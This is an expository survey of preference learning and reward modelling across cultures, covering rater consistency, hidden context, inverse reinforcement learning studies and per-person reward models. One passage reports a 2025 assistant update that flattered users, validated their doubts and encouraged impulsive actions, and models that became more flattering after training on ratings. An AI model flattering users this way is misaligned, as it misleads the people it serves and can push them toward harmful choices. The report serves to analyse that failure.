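If all the answers are similar, raters cannot show what else they might have wanted. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, comparing them will not reveal this difference, however many comparisons are collected.

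Zhang and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose the answer they preferred from four. One was the default answer of a Llama model. For most prompts, two of the others expressed opposite ends of a value dimension and the third balanced them. One dimension ran from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasis on self-expression.

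These dimensions come from the World Values Survey, where they account for much of the difference between countries, but they did not do so in this study. Preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, but the overall pattern was similar in all of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because their prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the original survey asked about subjects such as God and abortion. A country's answers to a values survey may therefore be a poor guide to how its people want a chatbot to handle everyday requests, such as writing a toast.

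The similarity comes from the main analysis, which left out every choice of the default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The comparison between the United States and India therefore uses only 39% of the American choices and 65% of the Indian ones. When the researchers included the default, preferences shifted towards self-expression, but people within each country still differed widely.

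The models differed from one another much less than the people did. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of human preferences. On average, 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented answer. Asking a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

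Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree. In PRISM, each prompt had a single rater.

### Newer data from 2026

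*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also recorded the reasons for people's preferences. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt, then wrote and rated criteria for a good answer. The criteria sometimes conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the answer should include relevant Islamic context, and another was that it should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it.

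The researchers released one version of the data that keeps such conflicts and another with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up study, both versions predicted the group's preferences better than an individual's. They agreed with the group's average ranking on about 75% of pairs, but predicted which of two answers an individual preferred only a little over 60% of the time.

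*PLURAL* (2026) instead generates its data, using answers to an international values survey to produce roughly 500,000 synthetic comparisons that represent people in 20 countries. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on this data better represented their national values. But a person may recognise an answer as typical of her country without wanting it herself. Zhang and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that survey differences carry over to everyday requests.

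### Habits of rating

Survey researchers distinguish what people think from their response style, the way they tend to answer a questionnaire. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) lists acquiescence (a tendency to agree), extreme responding (choosing the ends of the scale) and midpoint responding. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the acquiescence effect. People may agree because they don't like to contradict the apparent authority behind the questionnaire. If so, the effect could be larger where people defer more to authority, but whether this happens when people in different countries rate chatbots is an open question.

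The following invented raters all prefer answer A to answer B equally strongly.

| Rater | Score for A | Score for B | Gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60 | 40 | 20 | A |
| Generous (adds 15 points to everything) | 75 | 55 | 20 | A |
| Extreme | 90 | 10 | 80 | A |
| Cautious | 52 | 48 | 4 | A |

Averaging raw scores across people would mix up generosity with quality. Subtracting one of a rater's scores from the other removes the generous rater's extra points, but the extreme rater still appears to care 20 times as much as the cautious one. Keeping only which option each rater preferred removes this difference too, but the cautious rater's preference could still be lost if the developer counted close scores as ties. Kirk and colleagues used a tie threshold of five points when they ranked the PRISM models. They acknowledge that scores are less comparable between people than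 rankings are.

Reluctance to criticise matters most when people judge one answer at a time. Suppose that in each of two communities, 200 of every 1,000 answers are bad and nobody presses thumbs-down on a good answer. If users press it for half of the bad answers in the first community and a tenth in the second, the developer will receive 100 complaints per 1,000 answers from the first and 20 from the second. The assistant will seem to fail five times as often in the first community, and training will do more to correct the failures that people there dislike. A forced choice between two answers would help, because a polite rater can pick the better one without calling the other bad.

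Replacing people with AI raters would introduce other response patterns. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared 37 language models with human survey respondents and found that, on average, the models chose the ends of the scale less often and the midpoint more often.

### Equal preferences, unequal consistency

Comparisons do not solve every problem. Suppose two groups both value answer A one unit more than answer B, but the first chooses with a β of 2 and the second with a β of 0.5. Under the choice rule, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second 62%. A reward model that assumes a β of 1 works backwards from these shares:

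gap = log(share choosing A / share choosing B)

This gives a gap of 2.0 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The first group appears to care four times as much, although both care equally.

The generous rater's extra points disappeared because she added them to both answers. If c is a constant shift, then

β × [R(A) + c] − β × [R(B) + c] = β × [R(A) − R(B)]

The subtraction removes c but leaves β, which multiplies the gap itself.

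In a single group, a wrong β doesn't change the ranking of the answers. It also causes little error when two groups agree. If the groups above are the same size and the developer pools their choices, users choose A 75% of the time and the estimated gap is 1.1, close to the true value of 1.

The error matters when the groups disagree. Suppose the second group instead values B one unit more than A. The two preferences are equally strong, so neither answer is better on average. But A wins 88% of the time in the first group and 38% in the second, or 63% overall, and the reward model scores it 0.53 higher. If the second group valued B two units more, B would be better on average, yet A would still win 57% of the time. A and B would tie only if the second group's preference were four times as strong as the first's.

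Groups could differ in β for reasons unrelated to their values. Raters may be tired, hurried, new to chatbots or reading in a second language. PRISM recruited English speakers around the world, and those who read English less easily may have chosen less consistently.

The Community Alignment survey shows how hard it is to recognise such a difference in real data. If the default answer was better than each of the other three by the same amount, the choice rule implies that β times the gap was 1.55 for the American share of 61% and 0.48 for the Indian share of 35%. Americans may have liked the default about three times as much as Indians did, or liked it equally and chosen about three times as consistently. Indians may also have disagreed more with each other about which answer was best.

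Asking people the same question twice would help distinguish inconsistency within individuals from disagreement between them. If 62% of a group's choices favour A, each person may choose A 62% of the time, or 62% of people may always choose A and the rest always B. A person's two answers would match only 53% of the time in the first case, but always in the second. Separating a low β from a weak preference would still require choices with known payoffs.

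In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a rough measure of consistency. Two years after the original study, they invited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries back to talk to four models, then rank them and rate them on a scale. Participants ranked and rated the same model highest only 68.8% of the time. Ranking and rating are somewhat different tasks, so this figure is not a direct estimate of β. It also combines all the participants, so it cannot show whether consistency differed between countries.

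### What a reward model learns when it cannot identify raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's country, income, mood and instructions.

They prove that the standard procedure then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is compared equally often.

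This can be surprising. Suppose, for example, that 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to both of the others. If the developer had left out C, A would have scored highest. The raters' values are the same in both cases, so the choice of candidate answers can determine which group's preferred answer scores highest.

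Votes also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, American aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that 20% of users have low incomes and gain ten units from the information, while the rest lose one unit because they find it irrelevant. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units per user on average. But if everyone chooses what suits them best, 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the grant out, and the assistant learns not to mention it.

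If people follow the choice rule instead, those with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so their choices carry some information about strength. That information is limited because no answer can be chosen more than 100% of the time. In this example, the grant information would still win only 42% of comparisons. A group with a high β also chooses more consistently, which makes it look as if it cares more.

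Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, along with a mild technical condition. Random differences in taste might come close to meeting these conditions, but cultural differences probably would not, because they tend to affect some answers much more than others. For example, people in two countries might agree about recipes but disagree sharply about how to address a grandmother.

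They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can recover the average in every case. But real reward models also use the prompt, which may reveal part of the context. A question in Hindi is evidence about who is asking, and a reward model trained on enough Hindi comparisons could learn what Hindi speakers prefer. It would have less evidence if the same person wrote in English.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two. The drop revealed that raters had used different criteria, without labels for which criterion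 each had used. A developer could look for a similar drop after pooling ratings from several countries. However, the method does not distinguish inconsistent choices from hidden differences between raters, so a wide range of scores could mean either that raters disagree or that they choose carelessly.

### Evidence about deployed assistants

There is good evidence that raters' tendencies can affect a publicly released assistant. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Tests with a small number of users had not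 revealed the problem, because those users seemed to like the new model.

The *PRISM-X* experiment found a similar effect under controlled conditions. Models trained on the PRISM ratings became wordier, more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. Participants rated answers with these traits more highly, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

Neither case involved a comparison between countries. The claim that national differences in consistency or politeness distort current assistants is an inference from the mathematics and from survey research. It is plausible, but companies combine many signals, and some may already correct for such differences. The published accounts are not detailed enough to tell.

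Companies can also use international feedback without fitting a reward model to it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the rankings of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the company's Model Spec, which states how its models should behave. A model that applied the Spec agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Staff reviewed the disagreements, adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English, although they could explain their choices in their native language.

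A company with users in many countries could test for the distortion by showing some users in each country the same pair of answers twice, a few weeks apart, and checking how often their choices match. It could also ask users who did not press thumbs-down what they thought of the answer, making clear that criticism is welcome.

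## Learning a separate reward function for each group

When people in two communities behave differently, a developer can fit a reward function to each community instead of one to everybody. Researchers have recently tried this with players of a cooking game, drivers on motorways and survey answers from nine countries. A reward function learned this way can reproduce a group's typical behaviour, but that behaviour may come from the group's values, its manners or the situation in which the researchers observed it. The difference matters when a machine has to act in a new situation, because values are more likely to carry over than the other two.

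### Onions in a shared kitchen

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 190 adults in the United States who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino to play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about preparing meals against the clock. Each player ran one half of a kitchen for 60 seconds and earned ten points for every onion soup, which took three onions. The chef in the other half had to walk much further for onions and called for help whenever it passed the counter between the two halves empty-handed. Players could leave an onion there, which left them less time for their own soups. The players did not know that the other chef was a computer program.

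In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. Individuals within each group differed far more than the group averages did, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21.

The researchers then cut the first round into 2,958 short sequences, each running from the moment a player picked up an onion to the moment she put it in her own pot or on the shared counter. Players gave the onion away in 476 of these sequences (16%). The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from each group's sequences. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, an onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.27 to the Latino group and 0.08 to the White group. It was worth 1 to an artificial reference group that shared every onion and 0 to one that shared none.

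The learned values differ by a factor of more than three, although the players' sharing differed by a factor of less than two. The two ratios need not match, because a small change in reward can change many decisions or few. The learned values do not show that one group cares three times as much about others.

Oliveira and colleagues tested both reward functions in six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same in one. In all six kitchens, the reward function learned from Latino players favoured sharing more than the other one did.

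The researchers also applied the learned values to a donation game. At each of 100 steps, an AI agent with a good salary could keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers matched "the other agent has an onion" from the kitchen task by hand to "the other agent has the resource". The agent trained on Latino players again gave more. This follows almost directly from the learned values, because an agent that gets a reward of 0.27 when the other agent has money has more reason to donate than one that gets 0.08. No people played the donation game, so the result shows that a reward function can be reused in a new task, but not whether the players would have behaved as predicted. Oliveira and colleagues propose testing this. They also cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

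### What the sharing could mean

A player might pass an onion because she wants the other chef to do well, because she thinks it rude to ignore a request, or because she expects a favour in return. Or she might care little about her score, since everyone received the same payment however many soups they delivered. These motives all lead to the same move in the kitchen. But in the donation game the poorer agent never asks for anything, so a player who had only been answering requests might give nothing.

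The learning algorithm could not take this explanation into account. It described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the chef's distance from the stove and whether an onion lay on the counter, but none of them recorded whether the other chef had just called for help. Making the partner silent in some rounds would have shown how much of the sharing was a response to being asked.

The later rounds give some evidence that expectations about favours affected sharing. In the second round, players switched to the harder side of the kitchen, and half of them played with a program that gave them onions. Back on the easier side in the third round, those players shared much more than they had in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in the first round. If a minute of receiving help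 can change how much people share, the learned reward function partly describes what players expected of a stranger.

Differences in how consistently people choose can distort ratings, and here they could look like differences in generosity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone values cooking an onion two units more than giving it away, but one group chooses with a consistency (β) of 1 and the other, perhaps because it has played fewer video games, with a β of 0.7. The first group will give away 12% of its onions and the second 20%. An algorithm that assumes a β of 1 for both will wrongly infer that the second group is more generous.

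The group label is a poor guide to individuals in any case. The published test statistic implies that it explains about 4% of the variation in sharing. An earlier version of the paper, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained 8%. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, someone who guessed from the label alone whether a player was above or below the midpoint between the two averages would be right about 58% of the time. (The real distribution is lopsided, since nobody can share fewer than zero onions.)

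Gender was a more informative label than ethnicity. An appendix to the published paper reports that men shared more than women, and that this difference was twice as large as the cultural one. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the algorithm learned from each group's moves without adjusting for this. The cultural difference remained significant when the researchers took gender into account, but part of the difference between the two reward functions was probably due to gender.

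Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in a University of Washington account that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. With effects of this size, such a model would be wrong about many of its users. It could still do better than a model tuned to some other group if the company designed it to revise its estimate of each person's values quickly.

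### Motorways in three countries

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide driving into a part that all drivers share and a part that varies from place to place. They call the shared part the archetype. It is a neural network that takes in a car's speed, its acceleration and the nearness of surrounding vehicles, and produces 12 numbers. The local part is a list of 12 weights:

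value of an action = weight 1 × number 1 + … + weight 12 × number 12

The researchers trained the network on German motorway data with every weight fixed at 1. They then froze the network and adjusted only the weights, using 1.33% of a Chinese dataset or 2.2% of an American one. A small sample can be enough because there are so few weights to fit.

One of their measures was time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other at their current speeds. The table shows how many seconds each model's results were from those of real drivers.

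| Model | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| German model, unchanged | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| German model with local weights | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| Standard network, 30% of local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Standard network, 80% of local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The last two rows come from a different, standard kind of network trained from scratch. The comparison therefore doesn't separate any benefit of the new method's design from any benefit of its earlier training on German data. Even with all the local data, the standard network matched the drivers' rate of lane changes slightly less well than the new method did, which Lu and colleagues attribute to a weakness of such networks. To measure the benefit of the German data, they would have to train their own method from scratch on the same small local sample.

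The first two rows are a fairer comparison because only the weights differ. Local adjustment helps there, but the adjustment may have been to traffic rather than culture. Most German cars in the data travelled at 54 to 162 km/h, and most of the Chinese and American ones at 0 to 90. Lu and colleagues sorted drivers in each country into three equal groups by speed and acceleration. The "conservative" third averaged 8 km/h in China and 11 km/h in the United States. Even the "aggressive" third averaged only 54 and 46 km/h, no faster than the slowest typical German speeds. Drivers averaging 8 km/h on a motorway are usually stuck behind other cars, and the paper that Lu and colleagues cite for the Chinese data is about driving in congestion.

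Another of their results supports this. In Chinese traffic, the unchanged German model drove at nearly the same average speeds as the Chinese drivers, within 0.3 metres per second for each third. The model receives the surrounding traffic as input, which seems to have been enough to slow it down. However, a close match would be unsurprising if each prediction started from a driver's recorded speed. A better test of culture would compare drivers in equally dense traffic. If weights fitted to a German traffic jam resembled the Chinese ones, the Chinese weights would reflect congestion rather than culture.

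Small differences between the reported errors also deserve caution. For both countries, the paper gives exactly the same error for forward speed as for forward acceleration, and exactly the same error for sideways speed as for sideways acceleration, which is unlikely for such different quantities.

Even in matched traffic, the weights would not necessarily describe what drivers value, because the network learns by predicting the acceleration a human driver chose. Some drivers follow closely because they are in a hurry. Others might prefer a larger gap but follow closely because cars from the next lane would fill it. Copying local habits may be enough to make a self-driving car predictable to the drivers around it, but its passenger may not want it to drive the way people in her city do.

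### Rewarding the majority's answer

Language models can learn a group's values from a survey instead of from behaviour. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) selected 62 questions from the World Values Survey on which the prevailing opinion differed between countries. They turned each country's most common answer into a statement, such as one about whether work should come before leisure. During training, a second language model compared the replies of the model being trained with a given country's statements. The reward was +1 if a reply supported one of the statements, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive.

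The original model averaged 72.5 over nine countries, on a scale where 100 means that a model's survey answers are distributed exactly like a country's. A single model trained for all nine countries averaged 82.8. Nine separate models, one for each country, averaged 79.5, and the shared model did better in eight of the nine countries. The shared model had nine times as much training data as each separate model. The result therefore shows that splitting people into groups has a drawback, because each model learns from fewer examples, but it does not show that separate values are unnecessary.

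The survey supplied both the training statements and this test, so high scores are less surprising than they look. The reward also treats each country's majority view as the correct one. If 60% of a country's people put work first, a reply that favours leisure loses a point there, although 40% might agree with it. A reply that presents both views may lose a point as well, since one contradiction outweighs any support. Because the researchers dropped questions on which the countries' majorities agreed, the model learned from the differences between countries and from very little of what they have in common.

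### Why behaviour fits so many explanations

Better data would not be enough to tell values from habits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function. The other is a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, including all the person's mistakes and habits. (A human model is a machine's guess at the planner.) They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A player who always gives her onions away could be either of these:

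- She likes giving onions away, and does what she likes most.
- She hates giving onions away, and does what she hates most.

Both descriptions predict every move she will ever make. A third pair also fits, in which she wants nothing and simply hands over onions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly how the person would act in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. Without further assumptions, the possible harm is large, because whatever the machine decides to do, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that decision at least half as bad as the worst one available.

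The obvious reply is that the second description is absurd and the first is simpler. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that it does not select the right pair:

1. Take a program for the true pair. Put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly longer, so simplicity cannot tell a person's values from their exact opposite.
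2. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
3. "She wants nothing and does this" consists of the behaviour and a blank reward function. It is therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
4. The true pair has to state where the person goes wrong and by how much, such as why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. This makes it longer.

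The first three steps hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, take little code. The fourth step is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has a complete description of a real person to measure.

People work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that a machine needs such assumptions too. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. Some vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other studies in which people within one culture disagreed about which choice was rational. An engineer who tells a machine what a sensible person would do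 is therefore likely to give it the common sense of the engineer's own community.

### Learning habits where the goal is known

If a machine knows what someone is trying to achieve in a few tasks, it can study how she goes about it, and then use this knowledge in tasks where it does not know her goal. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested the idea with simulated people on grids where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The method has three steps:

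1. Show a neural network the rewards and the person's moves on 7,000 grids, and train it to predict the moves from the rewards.
2. Freeze the network, which now serves as a model of how this person plans.
3. On 1,000 further grids, search for the rewards that would make the network produce the moves the person made.

There were 12 types of simulated people. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, some were too confident or too cautious, and half the types also chose partly at random. Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward a machine would collect if it acted on what it had inferred. A machine that learned the planner collected 89.5% on average. With the same kind of network, a machine collected 79.7% if it assumed that everyone followed the choice rule, and 67.0% if it assumed that everyone acted perfectly.

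A version without known rewards began by assuming that people act almost perfectly, then adjusted its model of the person and its estimate of the rewards together. It reached 86.4%, but only 2.6% when the researchers removed the starting assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem explains this failure. With nothing to constrain either the model of the person or the estimate of the rewards, the algorithm found rewards that fitted the moves but were useless.

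The flexibility had a drawback, because a neural network only approximates a person's planning. For each of the five types that were biased but never random, a program that planned exactly and wrongly assumed perfect behaviour did better than the learned model (87.5% to 98.9%, against 81.0% to 91.8%). On some of the random types, however, the exact program collected under 9%. As with the literal robot in the grid game, a simple wrong model can beat a more sophisticated one, but only when people behave roughly as the simple model assumes.

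Known rewards would help in the onion game. Suppose the researchers ran extra rounds in which they paid players so that cooking an onion was worth exactly two units more than giving it away. If one group gave away 12% of its onions and the other 20%, the machine could calculate that their βs were 1 and 0.7, respectively. It would then correct for this difference in the ordinary game and infer the same taste for cooking in both groups.

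This approach no longer assumes that everyone plans alike, but it does assume that each person plans the same way in both kinds of task. Shah and colleagues themselves call this assumption strong. People may choose carefully when money is at stake and out of habit at home, and in a paid game they may drop the manners that a designer wants to measure. Designers may also be tempted to run the known tasks with a few dozen people from each country and apply the results to everyone there. A national average β would then become a new stereotype that people in some countries choose carelessly.

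### Separating a shared goal from personal style

Tennis players all want to win, but some rush the net and others wait for mistakes. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, estimate both parts at once by writing each player's reward function as a sum:

reward for player i = shared goal + αᵢ × style of player i

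The number αᵢ sets how much style counts. Many ways of dividing the reward between the shared goal and style would fit the data, so the method penalizes large style terms. As a result, whatever helps explain everyone's behaviour goes into the shared goal, and only the remainder goes into style.

One simulation used 20 strategies for balancing a pole on a moving cart, including leaning it to the left or right. The learned goal correlated almost perfectly with the true one (0.998), while a standard method that treated all the demonstrations as one person's work reached 0.51. In another simulation, a one-legged robot moved forward by hopping or crawling, and the correlations were 0.943 and, for the standard method, 0.89. The researchers then had ten students guide a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. After learning from them, the robot struck 83% of the balls.

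The method assumes that everyone puts the goal before the style. That is reasonable in table tennis, where the researchers kept only demonstrations that returned the ball. It is less obviously true at a dinner, where a host may care more about how she serves the food than about whether anyone is hungry.

Another difficulty is that the method separates what people share from what they don't, which is not the same as separating values from manners. If everyone in the data taps the lid of a teapot out of habit, the method treats the tap as part of the goal. It also treats a difference as style when two communities really want different things from a meal, and a machine might then ignore that difference as unimportant. The driving study separates its archetype from its local weights in the same way.

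The method also requires knowing which demonstrations belong to which style. The researchers told the students which stroke to perform, so the labels were certain. A developer who used nationality as the label would assign everyone from a country the same style. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping demonstrations by the behaviour itself, which would allow styles to vary within a country and be shared across countries.

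### Noticing that no explanation fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, show what happens when a robot cannot represent the real reason for a person's correction. In their example, a woman pushes away a robot arm that is carrying a cup too close to her. The robot doesn't track distance from people, but it does track the cup's height above the table, which her push happened to reduce. It therefore infers that she wants the cup lower.

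Their remedy is to ask how efficient her push was. If she had wanted the cup lower, she could have pressed straight down with much less effort. The robot compares the effort she made with the least effort that would have changed the height by the same amount:

estimated β = k / [2 × (her effort − least effort)]

Effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of ways a push can vary, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose the least effort is 1. A nearly straight push with an effort of 1.1 gives a β of 35, and a mostly sideways one with an effort of 5 gives about 0.9. A low β means the push makes little sense as a request about height, so the robot should learn little from it.

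Twelve people each corrected a moving robot arm in ways the robot could and could not represent. The robot's estimated confidence, β, was significantly higher when it could represent the correction. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) summarizes a later test with 12 people, in which the method substantially reduced unintended learning when the robot lacked the right concept and did no harm when the robot had it. A robot with low confidence can ignore the input, learn from it in proportion to its confidence, or stop and ask what the person meant.

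The robot now assumes that a wrong explanation will fit badly, instead of assuming that the right explanation is on the list. Bobu says the method's greatest drawback is that a wrong explanation sometimes fits well. In ritual politeness, for example, a guest who wants tea may say "No, thank you," which is exactly what a guest who didn't want tea would say, so the robot would be confident in the wrong explanation.

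The method could treat groups unequally even though it uses no group labels. If a robot's list of explanations comes from homes in one country, it will treat more of what people do elsewhere as random and give their behavior less weight. A developer could check for this by comparing the estimated β across communities. A low β for one person may mean she is clumsy, but a low β for most of a town probably means the robot lacks a concept that everyone there uses.

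### Choosing whom to ask

Some teachers are more informative than others, so a system that can choose among them needs fewer answers. The choice rule shows which teacher to pick. Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and the system has to learn whether the gap is one unit or two. The table shows how often each of three teachers would choose A.

| Teacher's β | Gap of one | Gap of two |
|---|---|---|
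| 0.2 | 55% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% |

The teacher with a β of 5 is the best person to ask which answer is better. But she picks A almost every time, whatever the size of the gap, so her choices reveal little about how much better A is. The teacher with a β of 1 is more useful for measuring that, because she sometimes picks B, and does so noticeably less often as the gap grows.

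This reasoning allows teachers to differ in consistency, but it still assumes that they share the same values and that each teacher's β is known, perhaps from questions with established answers. If their values differ, one teacher can't answer for another, however consistent they are. A system that favored consistent teachers might send most of its questions to people who read English easily, and then treat their preferences as everyone's.

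A developer could avoid this by reserving a share of the questions for each community and choosing the most informative teachers within that community. A group label does relatively little harm here, because the developer uses it only to choose whom to ask, and those people still give their own answers.

### A reward model for each person

Learning a reward function for each person is the most direct way to avoid treating everyone in a country alike. It also avoids the distortion that hidden differences between raters cause when a developer pools their ratings. But one person supplies very little data, as the reanalysis of the PRISM ratings showed.

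A common compromise in statistics is to start from the group and move towards the individual as evidence comes in:

estimate = w × the person's own average + (1 − w) × the group's average, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of times the system has observed her. The number k is large if her behaviour varies a lot from one occasion to the next, and small if people differ a lot from each other. In a hypothetical example, k is 1 and a player shares 0.30 onions per soup in every round.

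| Rounds observed | Estimate if she is labelled White | Estimate if she is labelled Latino |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The label strongly affects the estimate before the first round but has little effect after the ninth. How long a stereotype lasts depends on k. If the designers set k to 20 because they believed that members of a group are nearly all alike, the two estimates would still be 0.07 apart after nine rounds. They could instead estimate k from data. They could also leave out the label and start everyone from the overall average. Leaving it out would make the estimates somewhat less accurate in the first few rounds, but only very slightly where a label explains just 4% of the variation.

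The compromise replaces the assumption that group members are alike with the assumption that a person's future resembles her past. It also assumes that the system interprets her behaviour correctly. If a guest always refuses tea out of politeness, a personal model would assign a higher probability with every visit to her disliking it, because more observations of her behaviour don't help separate her planner from her reward function.

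### Asking the user

Asking people questions can distinguish between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. For example, a household robot might see a woman give vegetables to her neighbours every time they ask. She may like her neighbours to have vegetables, or she may think it rude to refuse. Both explanations predict that she will say yes to every request, so watching more requests won't help the robot decide between them.

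The robot could tell her that there are spare tomatoes and ask whether to take some next door, even though nobody has requested any. Suppose she would agree 90% of the time if she likes giving and 30% of the time if she only dislikes refusing. If the two explanations start out equally likely, a yes raises the probability that she likes giving to 75%, and a no lowers it to 12.5%. Recent methods for finding gaps in what a person has taught could help a robot generate such a question, provided that both explanations are among those it considers.

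The robot now assumes that her words, rather than her actions, reveal her wishes. But interpreting words also requires a model of the person. In a community where people feel obliged to agree to any generous suggestion, a woman who doesn't want what is suggested but dislikes refusing might say yes 80% of the time. A yes would then raise the probability that she wants it to just 53%, so the robot would learn almost nothing from her answer. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

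A robot can ask people questions without using a group label, although a designer may be tempted to use one to decide whom it asks, for instance by having it question foreigners and guess about everyone else. The language models in the test with Pia and Lisa were already poor at judging when they needed to ask a speaker a question, and a label would give them a bad reason for asking in place of a good one. With the woman who has the tomatoes, the robot might do better to say nothing and see what she does with them on a day when no neighbour comes to the door.
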